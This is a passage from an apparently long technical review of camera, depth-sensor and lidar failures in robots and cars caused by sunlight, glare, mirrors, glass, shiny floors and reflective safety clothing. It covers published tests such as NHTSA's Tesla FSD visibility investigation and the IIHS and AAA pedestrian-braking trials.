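Many robots also use a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Some of these cameras project a pattern of infrared dots and calculate distance from how the dots shift. Sunlight contains plenty of infrared, which can hide the pattern. If indoor light gives each pixel 100 electrons and a dot adds another 100, the dots are twice as bright as the gaps between them. If sunlight raises the background to 10,000 electrons, the dots are only 1% brighter than the gaps, a difference about as large as the random noise. A filter that admits only the projector's wavelength helps, but sunlight contains that wavelength too.

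Chandra, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robotic Perception and Adaptability through Sensor Fusion and Origami-Inspired Designs*, tested a small robot with a depth camera that compares two infrared views and can project a pattern to help with plain surfaces. In a sunlit outdoor area, 48% of the pixels in its depth images had no valid distance, compared with 21% in a featureless indoor corridor. When software added lidar readings, these figures fell to 18% outdoors and 11% indoors.

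Sunlight swamping the camera's pattern would explain the higher outdoor figure, but so might distance, because outdoor scenes tend to contain more distant surfaces and the pattern becomes too sparse beyond about three metres. The size of the improvement is also a bit puzzling, because the lidar scans a single plane, which normally crosses a camera image as a thin line. Part of the gain may come from how the software spreads those readings, or from differences between runs, since there were only three per sensor configuration in each place. Chandra and colleagues present the figures as a measure of how complete the depth images were and don't claim that the added distances were accurate.

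### Measured losses in sun glare and flashing lights

Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2023) collected 2,157 dashcam images of American traffic signs in strong sun glare for their dataset *GLARE*. Detectors trained on sign images without sun glare had a mean average precision of about 19 out of 100 on these images. Training on images with glare raised the best score to about 40, so the detectors had been missing signs that were at least partly visible.

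These figures don't isolate the effect of glare, because the two sets of training images also came from different cameras and roads. A cleaner test would use two photographs of the same sign, taken moments apart, one with the sun shining into the lens and one with it blocked. It's also unclear how well the results apply to recognising people, because signs have standard shapes and colours, while a person's outline changes with every step.

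Flashing lights produce a different pattern of errors. In *PaniCar*, detectors identified a car in the dark with high confidence, but when emergency lights flashed nearby, their confidence fluctuated and could drop below the detection threshold. The study covered 14 light patterns, four detectors and several commercial driver-assistance systems. Its proposed fix raised two detectors' average confidence in the car by 0.20 and the lower bound of their confidence by 0.33. The study was partly a response to 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. The tests show that flashing lights could contribute to such crashes, but not that they caused those 16.

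Flashes may disrupt a tracker less than steady sun glare, because the detector may find the car again between flashes. A slow flash could still be a problem if the tracker needs detections in several consecutive frames to confirm an object. The flashing beacons on forklifts may affect warehouse robots differently, because these beacons have other colours and flash patterns.

### The "bright sky" explanation of the 2016 Florida crash

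Brightness may not be needed to explain a crash, even when it seems the obvious cause. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove into the side of a truck's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Several weeks later, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky".

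Direct glare from the sun is an unlikely cause, because the car was heading east in the afternoon and the sun was behind its forward camera. Low contrast is more plausible. The sun would have lit the side of the trailer, and a white trailer and a bright sky can both come close to a pixel value of 255, which removes the edge between them.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, found in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck Near Williston, Florida* (2017) that Tesla had not designed the car's automated system to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the system did not identify the truck in this crash. Automatic braking at that time mainly addressed collisions with the rear of a vehicle ahead, so the car might have failed to brake under an overcast sky as well.

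The board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the car driver stay disengaged for long periods. The bright sky may also have made the trailer harder to see, as Tesla suggested. But better performance in bright light alone would probably not have prevented the crash, because the car also had a radar, which sunlight doesn't dazzle, and still didn't brake.

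### Degradation detection

Degradation detection lets a robot that can't see through glare recognize the problem and slow down, stop or ask for help. A simple version counts saturated pixels or measures how much contrast is left in each part of the image.

Esfahani and Wang tried a more elaborate approach. Glare tends to be bright, weakly coloured and low in contrast, so they combined these properties into a map and trained a neural network on the map together with the original image. Their data was 200 photographs from the web in which people had marked the glare by hand. On average, the best version found 76% of the glare pixels, but only 45% of the pixels it marked were glare. It classified 87% of all pixels correctly, a higher figure only because most pixels contain no glare.

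These results are from 2021 and from very few images, so newer methods may do much better. The difficulty is still real, because a plain white wall is also bright, colourless and low in contrast. Esfahani and Wang also describe earlier work by Andalibi and Chandler, who used a vehicle's position and heading, the slope of the road and the direction of the sun to work out where the sun should appear in the image. That avoids mistaking a wall for the sun, but it can't predict glare from lamps or reflections.

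Williams suggests using the state of the camera, the surroundings and a particular object to predict the chance of detecting that object. This is closer to what a robot needs, since glare over the path ahead matters much more than glare in an empty corner of the image. But it requires measuring how often the detector fails in each combination of conditions, which takes a lot of work.

Whatever the method, someone has to choose how severe the degradation must be before it triggers a warning. A cautious setting stops the robot too often, and a permissive one may give the warning too late.

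### The US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road, and the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system through a software update. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which that system failed to give a timely warning.

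The agency opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 because of the four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's 2024 document of the same name covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and narrowed the possible defect to the degradation detection. By then, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to analyse six later incidents.

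In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, had given no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. If an alert comes one second before impact, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) has 30 metres left, and the driver may need most of that second to reach the brake.

In additional crashes that came to light in material from Tesla, NHTSA found that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It isn't safe to assume that the same thing happened in all nine incidents, especially since the fatal one involved a pedestrian.

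Tesla began working on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time, though an earlier warning doesn't guarantee that a driver avoids a crash. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

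The investigation is good evidence that a warning system on a widely used product can fail in ordinary glare and fog, but it doesn't give a failure rate. NHTSA looked at crashes, so its count leaves out drives on which the warning worked, and its summaries don't separate glare from fog and dust. NHTSA also believes relevant crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said limitations in its own data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently.

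On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The phrase probably means that the neural network receives the sensor's raw values instead of a finished picture. This could help a good deal, because raw data often has 4,096 or more brightness levels instead of 256, and may retain some detail that looks washed out in the finished picture. But a saturated pixel is at its maximum in the raw data too, and the raw data also contains any light scattered by the lens or windscreen. It is therefore hard to believe, without test results, that the method eliminates the problem.

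NHTSA asked for such results in a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. It asked how photon-counting works, which cars have it and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It also asked for FSD's maximum detection distance and maximum classification distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has these figures and they become public, they would show much more directly than crash counts how much glare reduces both distances.

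In the letter, NHTSA also asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. It asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes had affected the rate of missed detections. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone.

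Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By late 2026, no published reply, recall or closure of the case had been found. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD in NHTSA visibility crash probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. On that schedule, this analysis would be finished by about September 2027.

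## Mirrors, glass, wet floors and polished metal

Strong light isn't the only thing that makes a shiny surface difficult for a camera. A matte surface scatters light in all directions, which physicists call diffuse reflection. In specular reflection, light leaves the surface mainly in one direction, at the same angle at which it arrived. (Retroreflective strips on safety clothing do neither, because they send light back towards its source.)

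Most surfaces reflect in both ways. The brightness $B$ that reaches a camera from one point on a surface is roughly

$$B = \frac{R_d L}{\pi} + R_s B_{\text{room}}$$

Here $L$ is the light falling on the surface in lux, $R_d$ is the share it scatters, and $R_s$ is the share it reflects like a mirror. $B_{\text{room}}$ is the brightness of whatever lies in the mirror direction. The mirrored part depends on the room and the camera's position, while the scattered part stays the same when the camera moves.

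In a room lit at 500 lux, a cabinet's glossy black paint ($R_d = 0.05$, $R_s = 0.04$) has a brightness of about 8 candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Where the camera sees the reflection of a ceiling lamp with a brightness of 10,000 cd/m², the reflection adds 400 cd/m². This makes the highlight about 50 times as bright as the surrounding paint, and it moves across the cabinet as the robot drives past.

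$R_s$ also rises at shallow angles. Water reflects about 2% of light that hits it straight on, but about 35% at 80 degrees from the perpendicular. A camera half a metre above the ground sees the floor at that angle a little under three metres ahead. So a wet floor can look like a mirror in the distance and like an ordinary floor close up.

### The errors that shiny surfaces cause

A person two metres in front of a flat mirror appears to stand two metres behind it. The reflection looks like a person, so a detector will usually label it "person", but nobody is at that position. The robot then slows down, waits or steers around a phantom object. On a wet floor, the phantom is upside down. *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) describes a way to isolate this kind of effect on water by painting the reflections out of the photographs and running the same detectors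 on both versions.

*Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) suggests that tracking can remove some false detections, because a reflection in one frame may be gone in the next. This probably works for brief reflections in shop windows, but it won't help much with a large mirror, where a reflection moves as smoothly as a real person. Checking whether a detected person's position fits the layout of the room is more promising. Park and Park (2021), in *Identifying Reflected Images From Object Detector in Indoor Environment Utilizing Depth Information*, found that mirrors severely degraded person detection indoors. Their software estimates where the walls are and uses depth readings to check whether each detected person could be at the measured position. A "person" behind a solid wall is probably a reflection, but one behind an internal window may be real.

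More often, a highlight makes the classifier miss an object. Suppose the black cabinet is in front of a white wall, and the exposure gives the wall a pixel value of 200. The paint then has a value of about 13, so the cabinet's edge has a contrast of 16:1. Where the highlight reaches the edge, it saturates at 255 and the contrast drops to 1.3:1. A highlight that runs across the whole cabinet can also make it look like two smaller objects. Standard classifiers depend heavily on outlines, so the score may well fall below the threshold, and the robot then treats the space as free. A robot that is standing still keeps the same bad view, but a moving robot has some protection because the highlight moves too and the tracker can bridge a short gap.

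Clear glass also leads to missed objects. The detector correctly labels the chair behind a glass door but outputs nothing for the door, so the robot plans a path through it. Lighting changes how much of what the camera sees in the glass is reflection. A typical pane lets through about 92% of the light and reflects about 8%. If the scene outside has a brightness of 5,000 by day and the room has 100, the pane shows 4,600 from outside and 8 from the room. At night, with the outside at 1, it shows about 0.9 from outside and still 8 from the room. The detector can therefore miss the door at noon and, in the evening, report a person's reflection in it as a real person.

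Polished metal scatters almost no light, so nearly all of its appearance comes from its surroundings. A steel trolley looks largely orange beside orange shelving and white beside a white wall. The likely error is a wrong class, which leads a sorting robot to put the part in the wrong bin or a mobile robot to pass the object with the wrong clearance. If the metal matches the background, the detector may miss it. Distorted edges reflected in curved metal may mislead standard classifiers more than reflected colours do, because these classifiers rely more on outlines than on colour. We found no published error rates for classifiers on polished metal. RoboLight includes glossy and metallic objects, but its tests measure whether a robot arm completes its task.

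### Robot arms in front of mirrors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, tested five control programs for robot arms in simulation. They kept the eight tasks and the starting positions the same and added one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a mirrored tabletop. Every program did worse in every arrangement, by an average of 11 to 57 percentage points. Some robots reached for an object's reflection, and some misjudged where the real object was. The tests didn't measure classification, but reaching for a reflection is what one would expect if the software treated it as a real object.

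An upright mirror is also an obstacle. For two of the programs, Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the trials with plain panels of the same size in the same places. They give the number of trials that failed only with the mirror and only with the panel, from which one can work out the success rates with panels:

| Added to the scene | WALL-OSS | Awomo-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5% | 60.8% |
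| One plain panel | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| One mirror | 21.7% | 15.8% |
| Two plain panels | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| Two mirrors | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| Mirrored tabletop | 25.0% | 10.0% |

With a single mirror, most of the loss also occurred with a plain panel, and reflections account for only about 4 to 8 points. With two mirrors, they account for about 19 and 33 points. Liu and colleagues correctly stress that at least half of the failures specific to mirrors happened without contact with the mirror or panel, but with one mirror there were only 8 such failures for WALL-OSS and 13 for Awomo-0.5, out of 120 trials each. Oddly, one plain panel also did more harm than two. The mirrored tabletop is probably the better test of reflections because it adds no obstacle, though it had no plain equivalent for comparison.

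One of the five programs was OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the arm by calling movement tools. It lost the least, falling from 65% to 62.5% with one mirror and to 47.5% on the mirrored tabletop. This isn't a fair ranking, because GPT-6 Astra had only 40 trials per arrangement and the programs had different execution budgets. Still, the result suggests that mirrors needn't be as damaging as they were for the other four.

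### How well software finds glass and mirrors

Software that marks which pixels show glass has improved a lot. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the software and a human annotator both marked, divided by the area that either marked. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on GDD, a public set of glass photographs. SAM3, a large general-purpose segmentation model from Meta, scored 0.815 and found about 90% of the glass pixels. YOLO-World, a fast detector that takes text prompts, scored 0.436. On a second dataset, SAM3 scored 0.713 and YOLO-World scored 0.230. A robot with a small onboard computer may have to use a weaker model than SAM3. The slimmed-down version that Guo and colleagues made for their robot scored 0.748 on GDD.

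Scores fall sharply in low light. In *GlassFormer*, Grover, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-only network on their own images of glass and mirrors. It scored 0.88 in good light and 0.49 in low light. These scores are mean IoU on different images, so they aren't directly comparable with the GDD figures.

*Context-measure* (2025) points out that mirrors are often hard to distinguish from their surroundings because their appearance comes largely from the scene they reflect. A 2022 method it evaluated scored 0.83 on one mirror dataset and 0.72 on another, on a measure that combines precision and recall. *MVMD* (2026) reports that existing methods often mistake wall frames or holes for mirrors, and fail when an object is directly in front of the mirror. The second failure is serious for a robot, which needs to distinguish a person near a mirror from their reflection. *Towards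 Reflected Object Detection* (2024) describes its benchmark as the first attempt to distinguish reflected objects from real ones. Most earlier work only tried to locate or remove reflective areas.

Finding glass in an image also doesn't show how far away it is. Guo and colleagues use SAM3 to mark the glass, then look for nearby window frames and posts in the lidar readings and fit a flat pane between them. They check the pane's angle against the edges of the glass in the image, because a 10-degree error would put the far end of a six-metre pane about a metre out of place, which may make a clear corridor look blocked. They can use later views to confirm or remove the pane.

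GlassGuard was tested over 2.1 kilometres of driving in nine scenes. With an ordinary camera, its map eventually included 82% of the glass, against 61% and 44% for two rival methods, and had far fewer false obstacles. At any given moment, the map contained 84% of the glass within two metres of the robot, allowing an error of one metre-wide map cell. With half-metre cells, the figure was 70%. One rival covered 98% of the nearby glass with metre-wide cells, but its map had 290 false cells per frame, compared with about 17 for GlassGuard. The tests did not measure how often the robot hit glass.

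### Navigation maps that discount unreliable depth

A robot can also stop relying on depth readings from glass or a shiny floor without identifying the surface. Shang-En Tsai developed a method of this kind for a depth camera that projects infrared dots. Shiny surfaces distort the dots, which leaves holes in the depth image and spikes at wrong distances. The spikes can build up in the robot's map as phantom obstacles.

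Two papers report the method. Tsai's *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (June 2026) is the shorter one. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) is later and fuller, but has the same author, the same 52 training recordings and the same success rates. Neither cites the other, but they clearly describe one study, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

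A small neural network gives each depth reading a reliability score $R$ between 0 and 1. To train it, Tsai combined five frames from slightly different positions and took the median depth $D^*$ wherever at least three frames agreed. The target score for a reading $D$ is

$$R^* = e^{-|D - D^*|/\sigma(D^*)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the camera's normal error at that distance. At two metres, $\sigma$ is about 1.8 centimetres, and a reading that is 10 centimetres off gets a target of 0.004. At five metres, the same error gets 0.38, because distant readings are less accurate anyway.

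The map divides the floor into cells, each with a probability $p$ that something is there. Readings with $R$ below 0.3 change nothing. In the fuller version, the others update the cell by

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.85\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.15\,\bigl[0.5 + R\,(o - 0.5)\bigr]$$

where $o$ is 1 for an obstacle and 0 for free space. A cell starts at 0.5 and becomes an obstacle above 0.7. Readings with $R = 0.9$ achieve this in four frames, while readings with $R$ at or below 0.4 never do, however often they repeat. If more than 40% of the image is unreliable, the robot's top speed drops from 0.5 to 0.15 metres per second.

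Tsai measured how often the robot reached a goal about 10 metres away in severe glare:

| Scene | Ordinary depth map | With reliability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective floor | 35.0% (14 of 40) | 94.5% (69 of 73) |
| Glass wall or automatic door | 42.5% (17 of 40) | 88.0% (44 of 50) |
| Glossy tile with window light | 15.5% (9 of 58) | 85.5% (47 of 55) |

Some runs crossed more than one scene, so they count in several rows. Across all runs in severe glare, collisions fell from 14 in 98 to 1 in 105. Without glare, the robot always reached its goal with either map.

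These are large gains in depth sensing, but the robot didn't have to classify anything, so the results don't show whether it would recognise a person on a shiny floor. The ordinary map is also a weak baseline. A network that fills in missing depth reached 81.5% in severe glare, against 91.4% overall for the new method. But it marked 6.5% of the truly blocked cells as free, compared with 1.8% for the new method and 1.2% for the ordinary map.

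The tests are Tsai's own, with one depth camera model on one robot, and the two papers don't fully agree. With the ordinary map, the robot made 6.84 emergency stops per 10 metres in the June version and 8.03 in the later one. Both report that bad readings fell from 45.2% to 5.4%, but the June version defines these as missing readings and the later one as wrong readings. An independent test would be valuable.

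Large mirrors, wet floors and glass façades remain failure cases. Tsai explains that when most of the view is unreliable, the map can leave out real obstacles. The way the network learns is probably a further problem. A highlight moves when the camera moves, so comparing five views reveals it. But the image in a flat mirror stays at a fixed position behind the glass, as a real object would, and so does a wall behind a clear pane. The five views would give the same wrong distance, and the network would learn to treat it as reliable.

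### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor helps when it fails for a different reason from the first. Chandra and colleagues' robot benefited from lidar in sunlight because the sun swamped the camera's infrared pattern but had much less effect on the lidar. A mirror misleads both sensors because it redirects their light along the same path. The laser pulse bounces off the mirror, hits the real person and returns the same way, so the lidar also places the person behind the mirror. A robot that accepts a detection because its camera and lidar agree will treat the reflection as a real person.

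Clear glass causes similar trouble, since a laser can pass through it and measure the wall beyond. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that lidar can detect glass from its specular reflection, but only reliably at close range and nearly straight on. A robot following a glass corridor is at a shallow angle to the glass for much of the way.

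A robot can also misplace obstacles when it combines two sensors that disagree. In the outdoor test by Chandra and colleagues, which included painted metal, polished tile and glossy signs, the camera and lidar distances differed by more than half a metre on 27% of the pixels that both sensors covered. In shaded parts of an indoor corridor, the figure was 4%. Sunlight and distance may explain much of the difference. The team's software averaged the two distances, giving the lidar a weight of 0.7. If the camera measures four metres and the lidar two, the result is 2.6 metres, where neither sensor detected anything. Keeping the nearer distance would be safer for avoiding collisions, although it produces more phantom obstacles.

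Disagreement can also be useful. *Glass Surface Segmentation with an RGB-D Camera via Weighted Feature Fusion* (2025) treats a depth camera's irregular readings on glass as a clue that glass is there. Grover and colleagues do something similar with radar. At their radar's frequency, glass has a relative permittivity $\varepsilon$ of about 6 to 8, and the share of power that its front surface reflects straight back is

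$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}-1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^2$$

Glass reflects between 18% and 23% of the radar signal, compared with about 4% of visible light. If the radar detects a surface at two metres while the depth camera measures five metres or gets no reading, the software marks those pixels as possible glass. Adding this information to the camera network raised its low-light score from 0.49 to 0.59 and made almost no difference in good light.

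Radar alone doesn't solve the problem, though. Grover and colleagues' radar gives only one main distance for a cone 40 degrees wide, about 2.2 metres across at three metres. A metal post in the cone could return the strongest echo and hide the glass. Without the colour image, the radar and depth readings scored 0.54 in low light and 0.47 in good light. Flat glass at an angle also reflects much of a radar beam away from the robot. The researchers show examples in which the combined system works from several angles, but they don't report how its score changes with angle. Their 1,800 images contained fewer mirrors than panes of clear glass, so the evidence for mirrors is weaker.

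Sound reflects off glass as well, but ultrasonic sensors have a short range and poor resolution. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) combined sonar with a camera system on a small drone and tested the drone flying towards a single pane, either straight on or at a 5-degree angle. A ground robot will meet many panes at much larger angles.

An extra sensor sometimes causes false detections. Dusty Robotics' *Why is my robot detecting obstacles that aren't there* explains that its robot projects infrared dots to help its two cameras measure depth. If the cameras have drifted slightly out of alignment, dots on a reflective surface can look like an obstacle. The company's remedy is a mode that turns off the dots, but this makes plain walls harder to detect.

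Changing the building may be easier than changing the robot. The vacuum-cleaner maker eufy warns that its laser-guided robots may bump into mirrors, and advises owners to keep the robot away from them or to place objects in front of them. Warehouse operators can put patterned film on glass doors, cover mirrors at robot height and mark both as solid walls on the robot's map. These measures don't help with puddles or polished trolleys, because nobody knows in advance where they will be.

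## High-visibility clothing

High-visibility clothing combines fluorescent fabric, which works mainly by day, with retroreflective strips, which work mainly at night, so a person wearing both looks very different on camera at noon and at midnight. Three sets of track tests have measured how this clothing affects pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a car function that detects a person ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. Some cars did as well or better with the clothing. Others braked at least some of the time for a dummy in ordinary clothes but hit it at full speed when it wore reflective strips.

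### How the fabric and the strips work

A fluorescent dye absorbs ultraviolet and blue light and gives off part of the energy as yellow-green or orange light. A yellow-green vest can therefore send back more green light than falls on it, which ordinary fabric can't do. In the pixel model used earlier, the vest's effective reflectance for green might be 1.1, compared with 0.8 for a white shirt. If $k \cdot L \cdot E$ is 250, the shirt has a green value of 200, while the vest would reach 275 but saturates at 255. The vest's folds may then disappear from the green channel, but its colour still separates it from most backgrounds.

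Daylight contains plenty of ultraviolet and blue light. Headlamps emit very little ultraviolet, and older halogen lamps are also weak in blue, so the dye adds less brightness at night.

Retroreflective strips contain tiny prisms or glass beads. Each prism has three faces at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. Each face reverses one component of the light's direction, so light travelling in direction $(a, b, c)$ leaves in direction $(-a, -b, -c)$, back towards its source. A bead does roughly the same by focusing the light onto a reflective layer behind it. Autotouring's *when safety isnt bright enough* points out that the lamp and the driver's eye must be close together for this to work. The same applies to a lamp and a camera.

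If a lamp casts $L$ lux on a person, the brightness of the strips and of the matte fabric around them is

$$B_{\text{strip}} = C L \qquad\qquad B_{\text{fabric}} = \frac{R L}{\pi}$$

where $R$ is the fabric's reflectance and $C$ measures how strongly the strip returns light towards the camera. The strip is therefore $\pi C / R$ times as bright as the fabric, however strong the lamp is.

$C$ falls steeply as the angle at the strip between the lamp and the camera widens. On a car with its camera 70 centimetres from a headlamp, this angle is 1 degree at 40 metres and 4 degrees at 10 metres. Suppose $C$ is 25 at 1 degree and 2 at 4 degrees. At 40 metres, the strip is then about 1,600 times as bright as black fabric with a reflectance of 0.05, and at 10 metres it is still about 130 times as bright.

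An ordinary 8-bit image can't show both the black fabric and the reflective strip. If the exposure gives the fabric a value of 10, the strip would need a value of nearly 16,000 at 40 metres, so it saturates. If the camera reduces the exposure until the strip fits under 255, the fabric drops to about 0.2, which the camera stores as zero. The road behind the person is dark at night, so the fabric blends into it. The image then contains a few bright bars where the strips cross the chest, arms and legs, and almost nothing that joins them into a body.

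In daylight, the reflective strips return most of the light towards the sun, so they look like dull grey tape. They appear as bright bars only when the light comes from close to the camera, as it does from a vehicle's own lamps.

### Strips, jackets and white clothing on a dark road

The earliest of the tests comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, used a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road in front of it. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

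- black clothing
- black trousers with a retroreflective jacket
- black clothing with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

The cars used their low beams, and light towers lit the crossing to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux. The researchers also tested the black outfit with high beams on the unlit road.

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. These totals don't isolate the effect of reflective clothing, because they pool every outfit, including the plain black clothes, with every level of lighting. On the unlit road with low beams, the CR-V didn't slow for the black outfit either, so no other outfit could have made it do worse. The totals also depend on the mix of conditions. The CR-V's collision rate would have been 100% in trials with limb strips alone and probably low in trials with white clothing under road lights.

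Measuring an outfit's effect requires comparing it with another outfit, using the same car in the same light. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) provides figures for this comparison. The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Light on the crossing | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Strips on limbs | White clothing |
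|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The CX-5's results are the clearest evidence that strips can do harm. At 20 lux, the car slowed by an average of 84% for the black outfit, to about 6 km/h, but it didn't slow at all when the researchers added strips to the same clothes. It also didn't slow for the strips at 0 and 10 lux, though it had slowed somewhat for plain black at both levels.

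The reflective jacket improved the CX-5's braking on the unlit road and at 10 lux but worsened it at 20 lux. The CR-V did as badly with the jacket as with the strips. White clothing helped the CR-V a great deal once there was some road lighting, but at 20 lux the CX-5 slowed much less for white than for black. So more conspicuous clothing can help or hurt, depending on the car and the lighting.

Extra light usually helped when the dummy wore black. On the unlit road, high beams raised the speed reduction from 0% to 40% for the CR-V and from 30% to 68% for the CX-5. With white clothing, the CR-V unexpectedly did worse at 20 lux than at 10, which may be chance. The Forester's one collision made up 2% of its trials, which implies 40 to 66 trials, or about three to five for each of the 13 combinations of outfit and lighting. Averages from so few trials can also combine full stops with runs in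 which the car never braked. The 0% speed reductions with limb strips are more convincing because they recur on two cars at all three light levels.

The strips don't defeat every system. The Forester stopped in time in every trial but one, with strips at 10 lux, and it still slowed by more than 80% in that trial. Subaru's system measures distance with a pair of cameras, which may help the car brake for an object that the software can't classify.

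These strips were on black fabric. IIHS describes their pattern as similar to that on road workers' clothing, which is generally bright orange or yellow. The test therefore isolates the effect of the strips quite well but doesn't measure the response to a complete safety outfit.

### Complete safety outfits by day and night

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) compares how cars' braking systems respond to a pedestrian dummy in high-visibility and ordinary clothing. AAA, a US motoring club, dressed an adult dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which together met Class 3 of the US standard for safety clothing. It tested the dummy in this outfit and in its ordinary, non-reflective clothes, using a 2024 Honda Accord and the 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3.

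The dummy crossed the road at 5 km/h on a robotic platform while the car approached at 40 km/h. The driver held that speed until the collision warning sounded, released the accelerator within half a second and did nothing else. The night runs began about an hour after sunset, with low beams and no street lighting. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, safety outfit | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, safety outfit |
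|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four cars | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs and never gave a warning. The newer versions avoided the dummy in ordinary clothes in 12 of 20 night runs, so night avoidance rose from 0% to 60%. This is a big improvement, but it covers only these four models.

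At night, the Accord did not respond to the dummy at all when it wore the safety outfit, although the bottom row alone would suggest that the outfit made no difference. When the dummy wore ordinary clothes, the car warned and braked in three of five runs, avoiding a collision in two and slowing to 17.5 km/h in the third. With the safety outfit, it gave no warning, did not brake and hit the dummy at about 40 km/h in all five runs. Five runs per outfit leave some room for chance, but the CR-V, another Honda, also did not respond to the limb strips in IIHS's test.

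The same Accord avoided the dummy in the safety outfit in every daytime run, with nearly the same warning distance as for ordinary clothes (17 to 18 metres). So the fabric's colour and the cut of the clothes can't have caused the night-time failure on their own. The most likely cause is the strips, which the headlamps light up at night.

The Malibu did better with the safety outfit. Its night warnings came at an average of 14.3 metres from the dummy, compared with 10.8 metres for ordinary clothes in the four runs with a warning. But it didn't brake any earlier. In the two collisions with the safety outfit, the warnings came earliest, at 16 and 18 metres, and the braking came latest, at about 6 metres. The car had evidently detected something in good time, but its confidence in the object's class or path may have been too low to trigger hard braking.

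The Model 3's results show that a car can avoid a collision without its emergency braking working. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the car gave a warning in every run but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because an electric car brakes gently when the driver releases the accelerator. AAA reports a deceleration of 0.2 g, at which a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h. In the three runs without a collision, the warning came at 25 to 27 metres, so the dummy had probably just walked clear of the car, which missed it by 14 to 22 centimetres. In the other two runs, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

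With the safety outfit by day, the Model 3 applied its emergency brakes in all five runs and avoided the dummy in four, with a gap of at most 10 centimetres. Because the gap was so small, the increase from three avoided collisions to four is weak evidence that clothing had an effect. The change in emergency braking, from none of five runs to all five, is more interesting. AAA links it to slightly later warnings with the safety outfit, which left less time for gentle braking to slow the car.

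### A plain vest, full workwear and a child with reflectors

In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. It first drove each car at several speeds towards adult and child dummies without safety clothing. The highest speed at which a car avoided a collision in each scenario became its reference speed for that scenario. ADAC then changed the dummies' clothing.

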